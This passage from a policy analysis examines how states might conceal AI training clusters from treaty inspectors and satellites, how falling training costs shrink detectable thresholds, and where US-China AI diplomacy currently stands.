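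A cluster behind the meter of a large factory would be much harder to notice. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 H100s. Inspectors would then have to pick sites at random. If they visit a share f of the possible hosts and there are n hidden clusters, their chance of finding at least one is:

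1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A training run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need about 131 such clusters. Inspectors who visited 2.3 percent of the hosts, or about 2,650 a year, would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A run of 10²⁵ operations would be harder to catch because it would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance.

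American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so the plan is fairly realistic for a government policing its own companies. It is much less realistic between rival states, because New START allowed just 18 inspections a year and a state that wanted to cheat could order its utilities to falsify the records. Parshall also assumes that inspectors find a hidden cluster every time they visit one. If they missed it half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

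Putting a larger cluster in an existing building avoids the construction work that satellite images show best, but analysts can use the same electricity estimate to narrow the search. A run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s at a single site, drawing 32 megawatts. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that, most of them refineries, chemical works, steel mills and other heavy industry. That is few enough that analysts could easily compare old and new images of each site and look for added cooling equipment.

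More exotic hiding places, such as the seabed, seem unlikely. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that powering 100,000 H100s on the seabed would be feasible and cooling them would be easy. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, interruptions occurred about every three hours, and technicians cannot readily reach a sealed underwater capsule. The heat would probably not show at the surface except in shallow, calm water. However, satellites could image the shipyards that built the capsules, and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to hide a data center underground or in what looks like an ordinary industrial building.

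### Cheaper AI and the shrinking threshold

A limit on the size of sites also weakens as AI becomes cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If the computing needed to train a model fell that fast, a model that required a 100-megawatt site this year would need less than 8 megawatts next year and about 0.6 the year after, so a threshold that covered the first site would miss the later ones.

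That is probably too pessimistic for training. Epoch AI's figure is based on the cost of answering test questions with a finished model. It includes cheaper chips as well as better software, and developers can make a small, cheap model by training it on a large one's answers. Rahman uses a separate estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for the main stage of training by a factor of three each year. If a treaty also restricts research, Rahman assumes improvements of only 50 percent a year.

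| Yearly improvement | Time for a 100 MW requirement to fall to 10 MW |
|---|---|
| 13-fold | 11 months |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |

Satellite images stop being useful for data centers below about ten megawatts. Unless research slows down, governments could therefore use them to enforce a limit aimed at a particular level of capability for perhaps two years, or less if chips also become more efficient. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more ordinary data centers and cause more false alarms.

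They could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper, as Scher and colleagues propose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including ways to uncover secret projects. Satellites can help very little with these checks, since a few researchers with modest computers can improve an algorithm in any office. Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers.

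Even if methods stopped improving, a pause would become harder to police as countries acquired more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that agree to stop developing better AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. In the main example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years, it would need less than six months. The stronger country then has less time to respond to cheating, so it has to watch more closely, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last about 32 months.

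The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, but the general argument is sound, and it affects how useful satellites would be. Building a new data center would give a rival state a year or more of warning, longer than the secret work would take, but converting an existing building might give none. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, includes a five-year pause and relies on chip counts and audits of data centers.

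### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, September 26, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold a new round of talks by November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

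*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the U.S. one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". The talks are to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The quoted passages contain no limit on AI and no provision for declarations, inspections or satellite monitoring. The understanding on military AI reached in Shenzhen two months later did not add either.

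Even the incident channel is vague. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Either side could use such a channel to ask about a suspicious building, but so far the other side has no obligation to answer.

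Some domestic laws already use thresholds for training computation. The European Union requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California requires developers who exceed 10²⁶ to report safety incidents. Neither law forbids training above its threshold or gives foreign governments the right to check what companies report.

If the United States and China negotiate limits on AI, they will have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. War on the Rocks, an American website on defense and foreign policy, compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, but neither number came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections. An AI agreement could leave a similar gap if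 it capped only the very large data centers that satellites can see.
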